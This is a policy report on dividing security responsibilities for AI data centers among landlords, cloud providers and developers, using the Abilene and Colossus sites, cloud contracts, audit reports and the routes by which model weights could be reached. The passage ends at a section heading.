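# Dividing Security Duties among Data-Center Owners, Cloud Providers and AI Developers

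## Who owns, runs and uses an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

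One company rarely owns everything in an AI data center. An investment fund may own the building, a construction company may operate it, a cloud company may own the computers, and the AI company whose model runs on them may own nothing there except data. Yet each firm controls something an intruder could use to steal or tamper with the model, such as door keys, a network switch or an administrator's account. Contracts and laws divide the job of protecting these things, but the division fails when two firms each assume the other is doing the job.

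### From the ground to the model

An AI data center has seven layers between the ground and the model. The bottom layer is the land and the building, including fences, guards, doors and cameras. Whoever controls these decides who can physically reach the servers. Power and cooling come next, with substations, backup generators, heat-removal equipment and sometimes a whole power plant. Cooling systems used to cool only the air in the room, but Converge Digest reports that newer sites such as the campus at Abilene, Texas, pipe liquid directly to the chips. The people who maintain the cooling may therefore have to work on the servers themselves.

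A server is a single computer in a rack, and accelerators are the chips inside it, usually GPUs, that do the model's arithmetic. Networks connect the accelerators to each other, to storage and to the outside world. A thief who steals a model remotely has to get it out through these networks.

The management plane is the separate network, controllers and software that technicians use to start, update, monitor and repair servers. Each server typically contains a small extra computer that stays on when the main machine is off. It can restart the machine or replace the low-level software that runs before anything else loads. An attacker who controls this computer has lower-level access to the server than any software the customer installs. Cloud software runs at a higher level, and providers use it to divide machines among customers, allot storage and check who is logging in.

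At the top are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which is expensive, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. SpaceX expects its coming models to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", or weights, according to its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. At one or two bytes each, those weights would take up a few terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but could strip out the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not call the copy back. Training data, software and customers' conversations need protection too, but the weights are the main asset at stake because they are easy to copy and their theft is hard to reverse.

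*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues published by RAND, an American research institute, contains the most common scale for rating how well model weights are protected. Its five security levels differ in the strongest attacker that the defenses can probably stop.

- SL1 defenses stop amateurs who use simple, widely available techniques.
- SL2 defenses stop most professional opportunists, meaning skilled individuals or small groups who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
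- SL3 defenses stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as an employee who has turned against the company.
- SL4 defenses stop most of the standard operations of the leading state hacking organizations.
- SL5 defenses stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A security level describes the whole path to the model weights, so it depends on the defenses of every company along that path. Suppose a developer defends its own offices and software at SL4 but rents servers from a provider whose administrators work behind SL2 defenses. If those administrators can reach the weights, the weights have roughly SL2 protection, regardless of how much the developer spent.

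### The parties and their usual arrangements

The facility owner is the company that owns or leases out the building and its power and cooling. If the owner hires another firm to run the site, that firm is the facility operator. The cloud provider owns or controls the servers and rents computing to others. The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and firms that rent out little besides GPUs are called neoclouds. The developer is the AI company that trains or runs the model, usually as a customer or tenant of the others.

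These parties combine in a few common ways. In the simplest, one company owns everything from the building to the model weights. In another, a cloud provider owns the buildings and servers and rents the servers to a developer, so the provider controls every layer below the developer's software. If the provider leases its buildings instead, the landlord is a third party.

How much the landlord does depends on the lease. *Neoclouds*, Measured AI's analysis of six neocloud companies, describes a site in Ward County, Texas, owned by Ionic Digital, which emerged from the bankruptcy of a bitcoin miner. Ionic leases the site to the neocloud Nscale. The lease makes Nscale pay for taxes, insurance, maintenance and construction, so Ionic mostly collects rent. Nscale plans to fill the site with about 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30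 days, and any security duties assigned to Nscale would then have to pass to another company at short notice.

In bare-metal service, which can be offered in any building, the developer rents whole physical servers with no provider software layer between itself and the machine. The developer controls what runs on the servers, but the provider still owns and repairs them and normally keeps the management plane. In colocation, the customer rents only space, power and cooling in someone else's data center and brings its own machines, so it normally controls the management plane as well. Neoclouds often start in colocation space. Nebius took about 5 MW in a Kansas City colocation facility in November 2024, according to Measured AI, and Lambda assembled most of its network from such space.

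These arrangements can be combined. For example, a developer can rent bare-metal servers from a neocloud that leases data-center space from a landlord. Each contract assigns security tasks only between the two firms that sign it.

### Abilene: a landlord, a builder, a cloud and a developer

The campus at Abilene shows a long chain in practice. It is the flagship of Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partners. (Some descriptions call Stargate a federal project, but private companies own and finance it.)

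Crusoe, a company that began by powering computers with waste gas from oil wells, develops the campus. In October 2024 it announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an advisory and investment firm. Crusoe (2024) described the project as more than 200 MW of capacity, built to suit its tenant, on the Lancium Clean Campus, named after the energy company Lancium. The joint venture owns the buildings. According to Measured AI, Crusoe sold 92.3% of the venture to Blue Owl's real-estate arm and kept 7.7% plus a $13 million development fee. CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development* lists Primary Digital as a joint sponsor with the Blue Owl funds, but because those two shares total 100%, Primary Digital may hold its interest inside Blue Owl's portion.

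According to CommercialSearch, Crusoe is designing, developing and operating the first two buildings, although it holds only a 7.7% stake. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) records a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase, and a single "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" that had leased the entire 206 MW long-term.

That tenant is Oracle, the software and cloud company, which holds a 15-year lease. According to Measured AI, Oracle, not Crusoe, supplies and installs the chips, and it began delivering the first racks in June 2025. The site went live on September 30, 2025, and OpenAI uses the computing through Oracle's cloud. OpenAI is Oracle's customer, and nothing in this arrangement makes it a party to Oracle's lease with the joint venture, even though its model weights are stored at the site.

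According to Converge Digest, construction of the campus's first phase began in June 2024 and construction of six more buildings began in March 2025, with the later buildings due to go live by mid-2026. Crusoe (2025) announced this second phase in May 2025 as part of a $15 billion joint venture for 1.2 gigawatts in all. Converge Digest gives up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 "systems" per building, while Measured AI gives up to 50,000 GPUs. The smaller figure must be right, because an NVL72 system is a rack of 72 GPUs and eight buildings sharing 1.2 gigawatts have only about 150 MW each. That allows 3 kilowatts for each of 50,000 GPUs, which is plausible once cooling and other equipment are included. With 50,000 racks per building, it would allow only about 42 watts per GPU. At 50,000 GPUs per building, the campus total is up to 400,000.

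Supplying power involves more firms. An on-site plant of more than 350 MW started up with the initial campus. Measured AI cautions that partners own some of the power supply for Crusoe's campuses and that some comes from the grid.

In March 2026 Microsoft took over a project next to OpenAI's site that OpenAI had declined to pursue, Fortune (2026) reported. Crusoe is building it. Microsoft's 900 MW portion should start up from mid-2027, which would bring the whole site to 2.1 GW. OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete in AI, will then depend on the same builder at the same location, though in separate buildings.

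### Colossus: a developer hosts its rival

The Colossus sites, in and around Memphis, Tennessee, have a much shorter and more unusual chain of companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the first site in 2024 to train its model Grok, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026. xAI reused the shell of an old factory and had its first computing cluster running in 122 days. For Grok, this was the simplest arrangement, because one company controlled everything from the building to the model weights.

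In May 2026 SpaceX began renting much of it to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a direct competitor of Grok. Grok's workload had not filled the first site, which held about 220,000 GPUs according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic was short of computing. Amendment No. 1 to SpaceX's prospectus gives a larger figure for Anthropic, "approximately 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs", because it covers both Colossus and Colossus II. It also lists processors, storage and networking. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the same passage from the first filing of May 20, which did not include a GPU count. Asianet Newsable reports that the first update came on June 1.

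Under these agreements, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026, and keeps ownership of its models and data. After the first three months, either side could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice, which would let SpaceX take the machines back for its own use. SpaceX also reported that it was training Grok 5, which competes with Anthropic's models, at Colossus II, one of the sites Anthropic uses.

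SpaceX states that it "own[s] and operate[s]" both sites, which total about 1.0 gigawatt. That establishes who runs them, but it is weaker evidence that SpaceX has legal title to every chip and turbine, since a company can describe a cluster as its own while a lender or leasing entity owns some of the equipment.

The deal has since expanded. Anthropic's commitments could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. The 90-day exit now follows non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX's total computing capacity had risen to 1.7 gigawatts by September 30, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, so the June 2026 count of 325,000 GPUs is probably too low for the end of the year. Google has also signed up, for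 roughly 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, which makes SpaceX landlord, cloud provider and competitor to two other developers.

The table sets the two chains side by side. The entries with "presumably" are inferences from who installs and rents out the machines.

| Layer | Abilene, Oracle's buildings | Colossus sites, Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Joint venture of Blue Owl funds and Crusoe | SpaceX |
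| Running the building and its cooling | Crusoe | SpaceX |
| Servers and accelerators | Oracle | SpaceX |
| Networks, management plane, cloud software | Oracle, presumably | SpaceX, presumably |
| Model weights | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Neither arrangement is clearly safer. At Abilene, more firms have people or equipment close to the model weights, and more contracts have to fit together. At Colossus, one company is responsible for everything beneath the developer, so it is easy to assign blame, but that company has a commercial interest in what its customer is doing.

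### How much an AI cloud rents

Abilene is closer to the usual arrangement. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave, the largest company that only rents out AI computing, held $99.4 billion of contracted future revenue and had more than a gigawatt of power in use. It had 49 data centers, about 42 of them in the United States, by Measured AI's count. Landlords owned nearly all of them, though CoreWeave has also bought a facility in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and expects to finish its first self-built data center later in 2026.

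CoreWeave has tried to get out of this position by buying Core Scientific, one of its main landlords. Core Scientific rejected an offer made in 2024. The two companies agreed on a $9 billion merger in July 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down that October. CoreWeave now leases about 590 MW across five of Core Scientific's sites, including one in Denton, Texas, that houses more than 50,000 of CoreWeave's GPUs.

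Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A developer that buys computing from Microsoft could in principle be using a CoreWeave server in a Core Scientific building, with three companies between the developer and the building's guards.

Many of these landlords, including Core Scientific, started in bitcoin mining. They have scarce land, substations and grid connections, and long experience of keeping machines running. But a bitcoin mine holds hardware worth stealing and hardly any customer secrets, so that experience is weak evidence that a landlord can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Other neoclouds depend on landlords even more than CoreWeave does. Fluidstack operates five American sites and owns none of the buildings. Google has guaranteed the lease payments at all five, so it has a financial stake in sites where it may have no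 security role.

### What a license would be

In AI policy, a license is a government's permission to operate a frontier compute facility, which is a site large enough to train or run the most capable models. The government can attach security conditions to the license and can withdraw it. The firm that holds it is the licensee. In the data-center trade, a license is a landlord's permission to use space. Nscale's agreement for 40 MW in Madison, North Carolina, is a license of this kind rather than a lease.

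As of autumn 2026, no country appears to issue government licenses for AI data centers, though data-center companies do need official approvals for construction, emissions from on-site turbines and connection to the grid. The closest equivalent is probably the US export license for advanced chips, which can impose security conditions on a data center abroad. Because it governs exports, it does not cover a site such as Abilene, where the chips stay in the United States. A government that wanted to license Abilene would have to decide whether the joint venture, Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI should hold the license, and each would have a reason to suggest one of the others.

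## How do cloud and colocation contracts divide security work?

Because no license assigns these duties, contracts divide most of the security work at an AI data center. The developer's agreement with its cloud provider covers the machines. If the cloud provider rents its building, a separate lease with the facility owner covers physical access, power and cooling. Only the cloud provider signs both contracts, so it is best placed to notice gaps or conflicts between them.

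### What the cloud provider secures

Cloud companies explain the division of security work to customers through a shared-responsibility model, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts on it. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, hardware, networks and virtualization layer (the software that splits one physical server into several virtual ones), while the customer protects its operating system, applications and data.

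The customer's share of security work depends on what it rents. It does the most when it rents a machine ("infrastructure as a service"). A customer of EC2, Amazon's virtual-server service, installs the security updates for its operating system and configures the firewall that Amazon supplies. On a managed platform ("platform as a service"), the provider also manages the operating system and the tools that run the customer's code. With a finished product such as hosted email ("software as a service"), the provider secures the application too, and the customer chooses the settings, decides who may log in and looks after its data. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) cautions that finished products differ widely in their security models, so customers have to check the terms of each one.

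Some duties stay with the customer whichever cloud service it buys. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists four: data, endpoints (the devices people use to connect), accounts and access management. Google Cloud lists only access policies and data. For an AI developer, the model weights are data. If a thief logs in with an employee's stolen password and copies the weights, that is the developer's failure under the standard division of duties, even if the provider runs everything else.

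At the other end of the scale are physical and environmental controls, which Amazon says the customer "fully inherits". Amazon provides the locks, guards and fire protection, and the customer's only role is to check them by reading Amazon's compliance documents. In between are controls such as patching, which each side performs on its own part of the system.

CoreWeave uses the same scheme with eight layers. The customer is responsible for the four that cover its own users and legal duties, its applications, its access rules and its data. CoreWeave is responsible for the platform, computing, network and physical layers. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* states that the company's duties "begin at the physical level", which includes data-center security, power and cooling. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for cloud companies that build on Nvidia's designs, divides duties among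 the operator, tenant and end user. It likewise makes the operator responsible for everything down to the physical security of the buildings.

None of these schemes includes landlords, although landlords own nearly all of CoreWeave's data centers. That is reasonable in a document for customers, who mainly want to know who is responsible. But CoreWeave can be responsible for a building's guards without employing them, and customers cannot tell from the model whether it does.

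Google Cloud is unusually open about the weaknesses of the shared-responsibility model. It says responsibilities for incident management "aren't easily defined" because many investigations need the provider's help, and it attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration. In response, it offers "shared fate", a package of preset secure configurations, advice and access to cyber-insurance from Munich Re and Allianz. Most of this helps customers with their own half of the security work. A frontier developer can probably configure a firewall without help and has more reason to worry about the provider's half.

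### What the facility owner secures

In ordinary colocation, several customers share one room. The facility owner supplies the fence, the guards, the cameras in the corridors and the desk where visitors show identification. Each customer rents locked cabinets or a cage, an area walled off with metal mesh, and gives the owner a list of people to admit. The guards check visitors against the list but do not know whether it is current, so the customer is responsible for removing technicians it has dismissed. Inside the cage, the customer secures its own machines and adds its own cameras if it wants to see who touches them.

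Many owners also sell "remote hands", a service in which technicians restart a server, reseat a cable or swap a failed drive on the tenant's instructions. Contracts commonly hold the tenant responsible for those instructions, even though the technicians work for the owner. Leases usually let the owner's staff enter the tenant's space to inspect it, make repairs or deal with an emergency. A tenant with secrets to protect can negotiate for advance notice and an escort, though the owner can normally skip both in an emergency.

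Owners generally keep control of the computer systems that run power and cooling, because these serve the whole building. Manufacturers that service the equipment often have remote access to these systems. The owner typically promises the tenant a certain temperature and uptime, but decides who may log in to the systems.

AI companies mostly rent on a larger scale, taking whole halls or buildings for a decade or more under wholesale leases. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes one such lease. In August 2025, a subsidiary of Applied Digital, which builds and leases data centers, leased CoreWeave a building with six data halls. The owner must provide on-site guards around the clock, key cards for both the building and CoreWeave's premises, and video surveillance. These must meet a detailed schedule, but Applied Digital left the schedules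 out of the public filing, as the regulator's rules allow, so outsiders can't see the detailed requirements.

The owner also operates much of this building. The lease counts the electrical, cooling, fire, access-control and telecommunications equipment as building systems, which the owner maintains to its own standards and timetable. CoreWeave can ask to change the timetable, and the owner then estimates the extra cost. The lease also provides for CoreWeave to let its customers install equipment in the halls, which could put a fourth company's machines, and presumably its technicians, in a building whose owner has no contract with that company.

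CoreWeave's lease gives it some say over who becomes its landlord by defining an "acceptable counterparty" to take over the property or the lease. The buyer must not be CoreWeave's competitor, its opponent in a major lawsuit or under sanctions. It must have enough money, and it or its operator must have experience with similar sites, including liquid cooling. It would also have to keep the owner's existing promises, including the access-control schedule. But the lease has no separate test of the buyer's security record or of its foreign ties short of sanctions.

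Other leases leave the tenant far more to do. A powered shell is a building with an electricity supply but little of the equipment a data hall needs, so the tenant fits it out. In one powered-shell lease reproduced by Law Insider, a library of contract texts, the building systems include heating and air conditioning only in a shared operational space. For the shells, they include only an air-circulation system, so the tenant presumably installs and runs its own cooling. The owner still provides "campus security services", which include security at the check-in desk and control over who enters the site.

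Nscale's lease in Ward County is a triple-net lease, which passes the property's running costs to the tenant. Such a lease settles only who pays, so the owner can still run the building and bill the tenant. But a tenant that occupies a whole building and pays for all its upkeep often runs it too, hiring the maintenance crews and sometimes the guards. The owner is then an investor who may know little about what happens inside, and the tenant is the facility operator for security purposes.

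Side agreements can give other parties access rights. Under one that Law Insider reproduces, a landlord must let Google into space leased by Fluidstack when that lease ends, so that Google can remove its property, with a transition period of up to 120 days. Besides being a guarantor at such a site, Google can therefore have equipment there and a right to send people in when the tenant responsible for the space may have defaulted.

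Outsiders often cannot tell which company is using a data center. In May 2026 Hut 8, a bitcoin miner turned data-center company, announced a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for an AI site in Nueces County, Texas. It declined to name the tenant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center for at Least $9.8 Billion* (2026). This secrecy has a security benefit, since a spy has to find the model before stealing it, but it also means that nobody outside the deal can check whether the parties' security duties leave gaps.

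### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, is one of the few contracts for frontier computing that the public can read. CoreWeave (2025) announced that the companies' deals had reached a total of about $22.4 billion by that September. The OpenAI agreement covers bare-metal servers, while CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, covers managed services as well as rented machines. CoreWeave removed prices, deadlines and liability amounts from the public copies of both contracts and did not file the security exhibit for either.

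The basic split follows the shared-responsibility model. OpenAI is "solely responsible" for securing its environment and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or one of its subcontractors causes an incident by breaching the security standards. Because the service is bare metal, OpenAI is probably also responsible for the operating system, which CoreWeave runs in its standard offering.

CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own and other customers' data, meet the standards in the unpublished exhibit, and meet recognized industry standards for similar cloud services, such as SOC 2 and ISO. Anything stricter counts as a request for a new feature. OpenAI would have to order it at cost plus a margin, and CoreWeave may decline if it is technologically or commercially impracticable. So if a government required only OpenAI to reach SL4, OpenAI would have to buy much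 of that security from CoreWeave, which might refuse to sell it. A rule that bound CoreWeave directly would work differently, because CoreWeave promises in the same agreement to obey the laws that apply to its services.

OpenAI may test CoreWeave's defenses by scanning them and trying to break in, a stronger right than customers usually get. It must give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information, except that results about systems built to OpenAI's specifications are the confidential information of both companies. OpenAI therefore could not freely show the results to a regulator or another customer, though it could comply with a legal order. The body of the agreement lets OpenAI ask for information about CoreWeave's security standards but gives it no right to send auditors into the buildings, though the unpublished exhibit may contain one.

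CoreWeave also supplies "smart hands", the same kind of service as remote hands, to repair computing and network equipment. It may look at OpenAI's data only where the law compels it to, and it must give notice first. Its general storage terms are looser, limiting employees' access to customer data to "critical operations". Meta's agreement also permits more access than OpenAI's, including to investigate credible security risks. These terms are all promises about conduct, and a technician who intends to break one still has physical access to the server.

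After a break-in, each company leads the investigation of its own systems. OpenAI must tell CoreWeave within 72 hours about an incident affecting CoreWeave's systems. CoreWeave must warn OpenAI "without undue delay" and within a period that is left out of the public copy of the contract. If an attacker enters through CoreWeave's management plane and reaches OpenAI's environment, the companies have to cooperate in the way that Google Cloud considers hard to define.

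CoreWeave's agreements with Meta and OpenAI give it different powers in an emergency. Under Meta's, CoreWeave may suspend service at its sole discretion to protect the security of its network or its suppliers' systems. OpenAI's agreement doesn't allow this, but it does allow suspension for a court order, a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, agreed maintenance, unpaid bills, events beyond CoreWeave's control or a request by OpenAI under the security standards. This gives OpenAI more reliable service, since CoreWeave can't halt a training run on its own judgment of a security risk. But CoreWeave might see signs of a theft in progress and have no clear right to cut the connection without OpenAI's consent.

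### Who pays if the landlord's guard lets in a thief?

Suppose an intruder gets past a guard at a building CoreWeave leases, reaches a server and copies a developer's model weights. If the lease resembles Applied Digital's and the cloud agreement resembles OpenAI's, the developer has no contract with the building's owner. It would normally have to claim against CoreWeave, which would then claim against the owner.

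The developer's claim depends partly on whether the facility owner is CoreWeave's subcontractor. CoreWeave is responsible for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own, and a subcontractor's gross negligence lifts the limits on liability. A company that only leases out a building might instead be a supplier, which the agreement lists separately. The list of approved subcontractors is blacked out. CoreWeave would still have its own duty to maintain physical safeguards, but it could argue that it met that duty by choosing a reputable landlord.

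The parties would also dispute what kind of breach had occurred. The OpenAI agreement has a general cap on each side's liability and a separate, presumably higher, cap for breaches of the security standards. Breaches of confidentiality have no cap. If the theft counts as CoreWeave's failure to keep OpenAI's confidential information safe, OpenAI could claim without limit, including for lost revenue. If it counts only as a breach of the security standards, the separate cap applies and OpenAI could not recover its own lost revenue, which is probably most of what it would lose. Meta's agreement rules out this argument by stating that a breach of the security section is not a breach of confidentiality.

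The facility owner's liability cap would limit any claim CoreWeave made against the owner, and Applied Digital also redacted the amount of that cap. If the cap is lower than CoreWeave's liability to the developer, CoreWeave bears the difference. The owner, which controls the guards, would then have the least money at stake in whether they do their job. Public documents do not show whether the cap is lower, and CoreWeave may have negotiated the caps to match.

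Meta's agreement protects against this with a flow-down clause, a contract term that passes duties on to suppliers, which the body of OpenAI's agreement lacks. Under Meta's clause, CoreWeave must make sure that every subcontractor expressly accepts the obligations that apply to its part of the work. In OpenAI's agreement, CoreWeave promises that its subcontractors will comply and accepts liability if they don't. This lets OpenAI sue CoreWeave but does not by itself make the subcontractors sign anything. OpenAI got better terms on third-party claims. CoreWeave will cover claims against OpenAI over security incidents to the extent that CoreWeave's own breach caused them, while Meta's equivalent protection covers only claims over intellectual property and contract rights.

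### What a SOC 2 report leaves out

A developer that cannot inspect a building usually relies on an audit report. The most common is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether a service company's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Each company designs its own controls to meet the criteria, so two companies with clean reports can have very different defenses. The reports also do not rate those defenses against any particular attacker.

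When the audited company relies on a supplier, such as a landlord that controls door access, the auditor can use either the inclusive or the carve-out method. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the report names the supplier's service and lists the controls that the company assumes the supplier has, but the auditor does not test them. Carve-outs are common because they are easier to arrange. Reports also list "complementary user entity controls", the tasks that customers must perform for the system to be secure.

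If the dismissed technician in the earlier example had worked for the cloud provider, all three companies could receive clean audit reports while the technician's badge still worked. The facility owner's auditor tests the badge system and assumes that the cloud provider reports departures. The cloud provider's auditor excludes the doors and assumes that the facility owner controls them. The developer's auditor excludes the cloud provider. A careful auditor would check whether the cloud provider sends its departure notices, but nobody is responsible for comparing the three reports.

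CoreWeave requires its colocation providers to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international security-management standard, throughout their contracts. But a developer that wanted to see a colocation provider's SOC 2 report would still have to get it through CoreWeave or ask the provider, with which it has no contract. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and companies share them only with selected readers.

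### One accountable party for each activity?

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project at the standards body OASIS Open, has tried to extend the shared-responsibility model to AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on May 26, rests on the principle that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". The accountable party answers for the result, while others may be responsible for doing the work or may support it. In one of CoSAI's tables, for example, the cloud provider is responsible for identity and access management, while the organization using the AI system is accountable for it.

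CoSAI sorts activities into five layers. The top layer covers the business that uses the AI and the regulations it must follow. The layers below it cover information, applications, the platform that runs the model, and the model's supply chain, including its training data. In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such tricks, the cloud provider for keeping customers' processes apart, the application developer for input checks and access limits, and the deploying organization for classifying its data properly.

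The detailed tables mostly follow the rule of one accountable party for each component, but CoSAI departs from it elsewhere. Its list of the evidence that each layer should produce names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. That is defensible, since a layer contains several components, each of which could have its own owner. It is harder to defend "shared accountability" between the agent's provider and the application developer for highly autonomous AI agents. The summary matrix for rented infrastructure is the hardest to defend. It marks every layer as "customer-owned" for the customer, which CoSAI defines as full accountability, and as "provider-managed" for the provider, which it defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. A separate table resolves the conflict by assigning the operating system and model software to the customer, and the computers, storage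 and networks to the provider, but a busy contract manager is likely to copy the summary matrix instead.

CoSAI's layers do not include the building. The lowest is "AI compute infrastructure", for which the cloud or platform provider is accountable, with support from the model provider. CoSAI describes eight roles, from data provider to end user, and none of them owns a building or runs its power and cooling. The cloud provider's job of protecting infrastructure from unauthorized access could be read to include physical security, which would match CoreWeave's customer documents. Even then, no role would cover the landlord's part of the work. The main evidence CoSAI expects for the platform layer includes a SOC 2 report, which may exclude the landlord's controls.

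CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts, so a company could complete its tables perfectly and still have no remedy when a named party does nothing. CoSAI recommends that customers put consequences into their contracts at each boundary between layers. That is sensible advice for a developer dealing with its cloud provider, but it doesn't help with a facility owner two contracts away.

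### Who does what today

The table shows the usual division in three arrangements. The middle column is based on CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI and a lease like Applied Digital's, and the entry marked "presumably" is inferred from bare-metal practice. The last column gives common colocation terms, which individual contracts can change.

| Layer | Rented virtual machines in the provider's own building | Bare-metal servers in a leased building | Developer's own machines in colocation |
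|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, doors and cameras | Cloud provider | Facility owner does the work; cloud provider answers to the developer | Facility owner outside the cage, developer inside it |
| Power and cooling | Cloud provider | Facility owner, or the cloud provider in a powered shell | Facility owner |
| Server repairs | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Developer, sometimes through the owner's remote hands |
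| Management plane | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, presumably | Developer |
| Networks | Cloud provider; developer sets its firewall rules | Cloud provider; developer secures its own environment | Developer inside its space |
| Operating system | Cloud provider for the host, developer for its virtual machines | Developer | Developer |
| Accounts and access rules | Developer | Developer | Developer |
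| Model weights | Developer | Developer, except where the cloud provider's breach causes the loss | Developer |

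## Who besides the developer can reach the model weights?

The developer usually has to protect the model weights, but employees of other companies often work on the machines that hold them. Contracts forbid most of these people to look at the weights. Whether they could copy the weights anyway depends on where the weights are at the time and who controls the equipment there. A thief needs only one complete copy, and a model in daily use exists in many copies on drives, in memory and in transit between machines.

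### From storage to the chips

Finished weights are first stored as files, usually in object storage, a system that spreads files over many drives and delivers them on request. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes object storage as one of several storage tiers, along with shared file systems and the drives inside each server. The same weights may be in every tier.

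Cloud providers normally encrypt stored files, which protects the weights from someone who steals a drive without the key, but not from someone who can use the key. The provider often runs the service that keeps the keys, so an administrator who could change the permissions on both the files and the keys could read the weights. Large providers tend to split these powers between teams and log their use. A developer can also keep the key on its own equipment, but it has to release the key each time a server loads the model.

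To run the model, a server decrypts the files and puts the weights in host memory, the working memory attached to its main processor. Unless the server uses confidential computing, any software with full control of the machine can then read them. On a rented virtual machine, that includes the provider's virtualization layer. On a bare-metal server, the software with full control is the developer's operating system and the firmware, the low-level software beneath it. Someone with physical access to the server can also try to read the memory chips directly or plug in a device that copies their contents. Such attacks take skill, and newer servers restrict what plugged-in devices can read, but a repair technician has a legitimate reason to open the case.

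The server then copies the weights to the accelerators' own memory, which is harder to tap than a separate memory module because it is built into the same package as the chip. A frontier model also doesn't fit on one chip. Each GPU of the type installed at Abilene has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, so a model of 2 terabytes needs at least eleven of them. A thief with access to a single GPU would get only part of the model, but controlling the software on a full rack of 72 GPUs could expose all of it.

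Other customers can also be a risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears a GPU's memory when a job ends, the next tenant may be able to read what remains. A frontier developer that rents a whole cluster for years faces this risk mainly when the rental ends, or when the provider takes back a server for repair and gives it to someone else. Guo and Tomlinson also cite experiments in which attackers badly reduced a model's accuracy by changing bits in GPU memory, which sabotages the weights without stealing them.

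### Networks, checkpoints and dead drives

Because the model is spread over many GPUs, the machines constantly exchange data over very fast networks. To save time, these networks let one machine read and write another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system, so an attacker on the network may be able to reach memory without logging in. Loading a model moves all of its weights across a network, and some training methods pass parts of the weights between GPUs at every step. Operators often leave this traffic unencrypted to keep it fast. If the provider owns the network switches, its engineers control the settings that keep customers apart, and they could also send a copy of the traffic to a machine of their choice.

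Some companies now train one model across several sites. Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that attackers could intercept traffic on such long-distance links. The companies that own or maintain the cables could therefore also reach the model.

Training also leaves many copies of the weights. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart after a failure. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers save often. A full checkpoint usually also contains running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, which can make it about three times the size of the weights alone. The larger file takes longer to steal, but the running averages would let a thief continue the training. An early checkpoint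 may also lack the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer decides how many checkpoints to keep, but the provider's storage administrators can reach them by the same routes as the finished weights. Backups may be at another site with different staff.

Servers often keep a copy of the weights on their own drives so that they can restart quickly. When a drive fails, a technician removes it, and it is shredded or returned to the manufacturer for a replacement. A broken drive may no longer accept an erase command even though a specialist could still read it, so its data has to be encrypted from the start. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists secure media destruction among the company's own physical controls. On rented servers, the provider's staff usually dispose of the drive, and the developer has to rely on their paperwork.

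The size of the weights gives defenders some help because large files take longer to steal. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Copying out 2 terabytes would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team a fair chance to notice. Such a limit works only on the routes it covers. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and it may not cover the provider's management network.

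### Why the management plane matters

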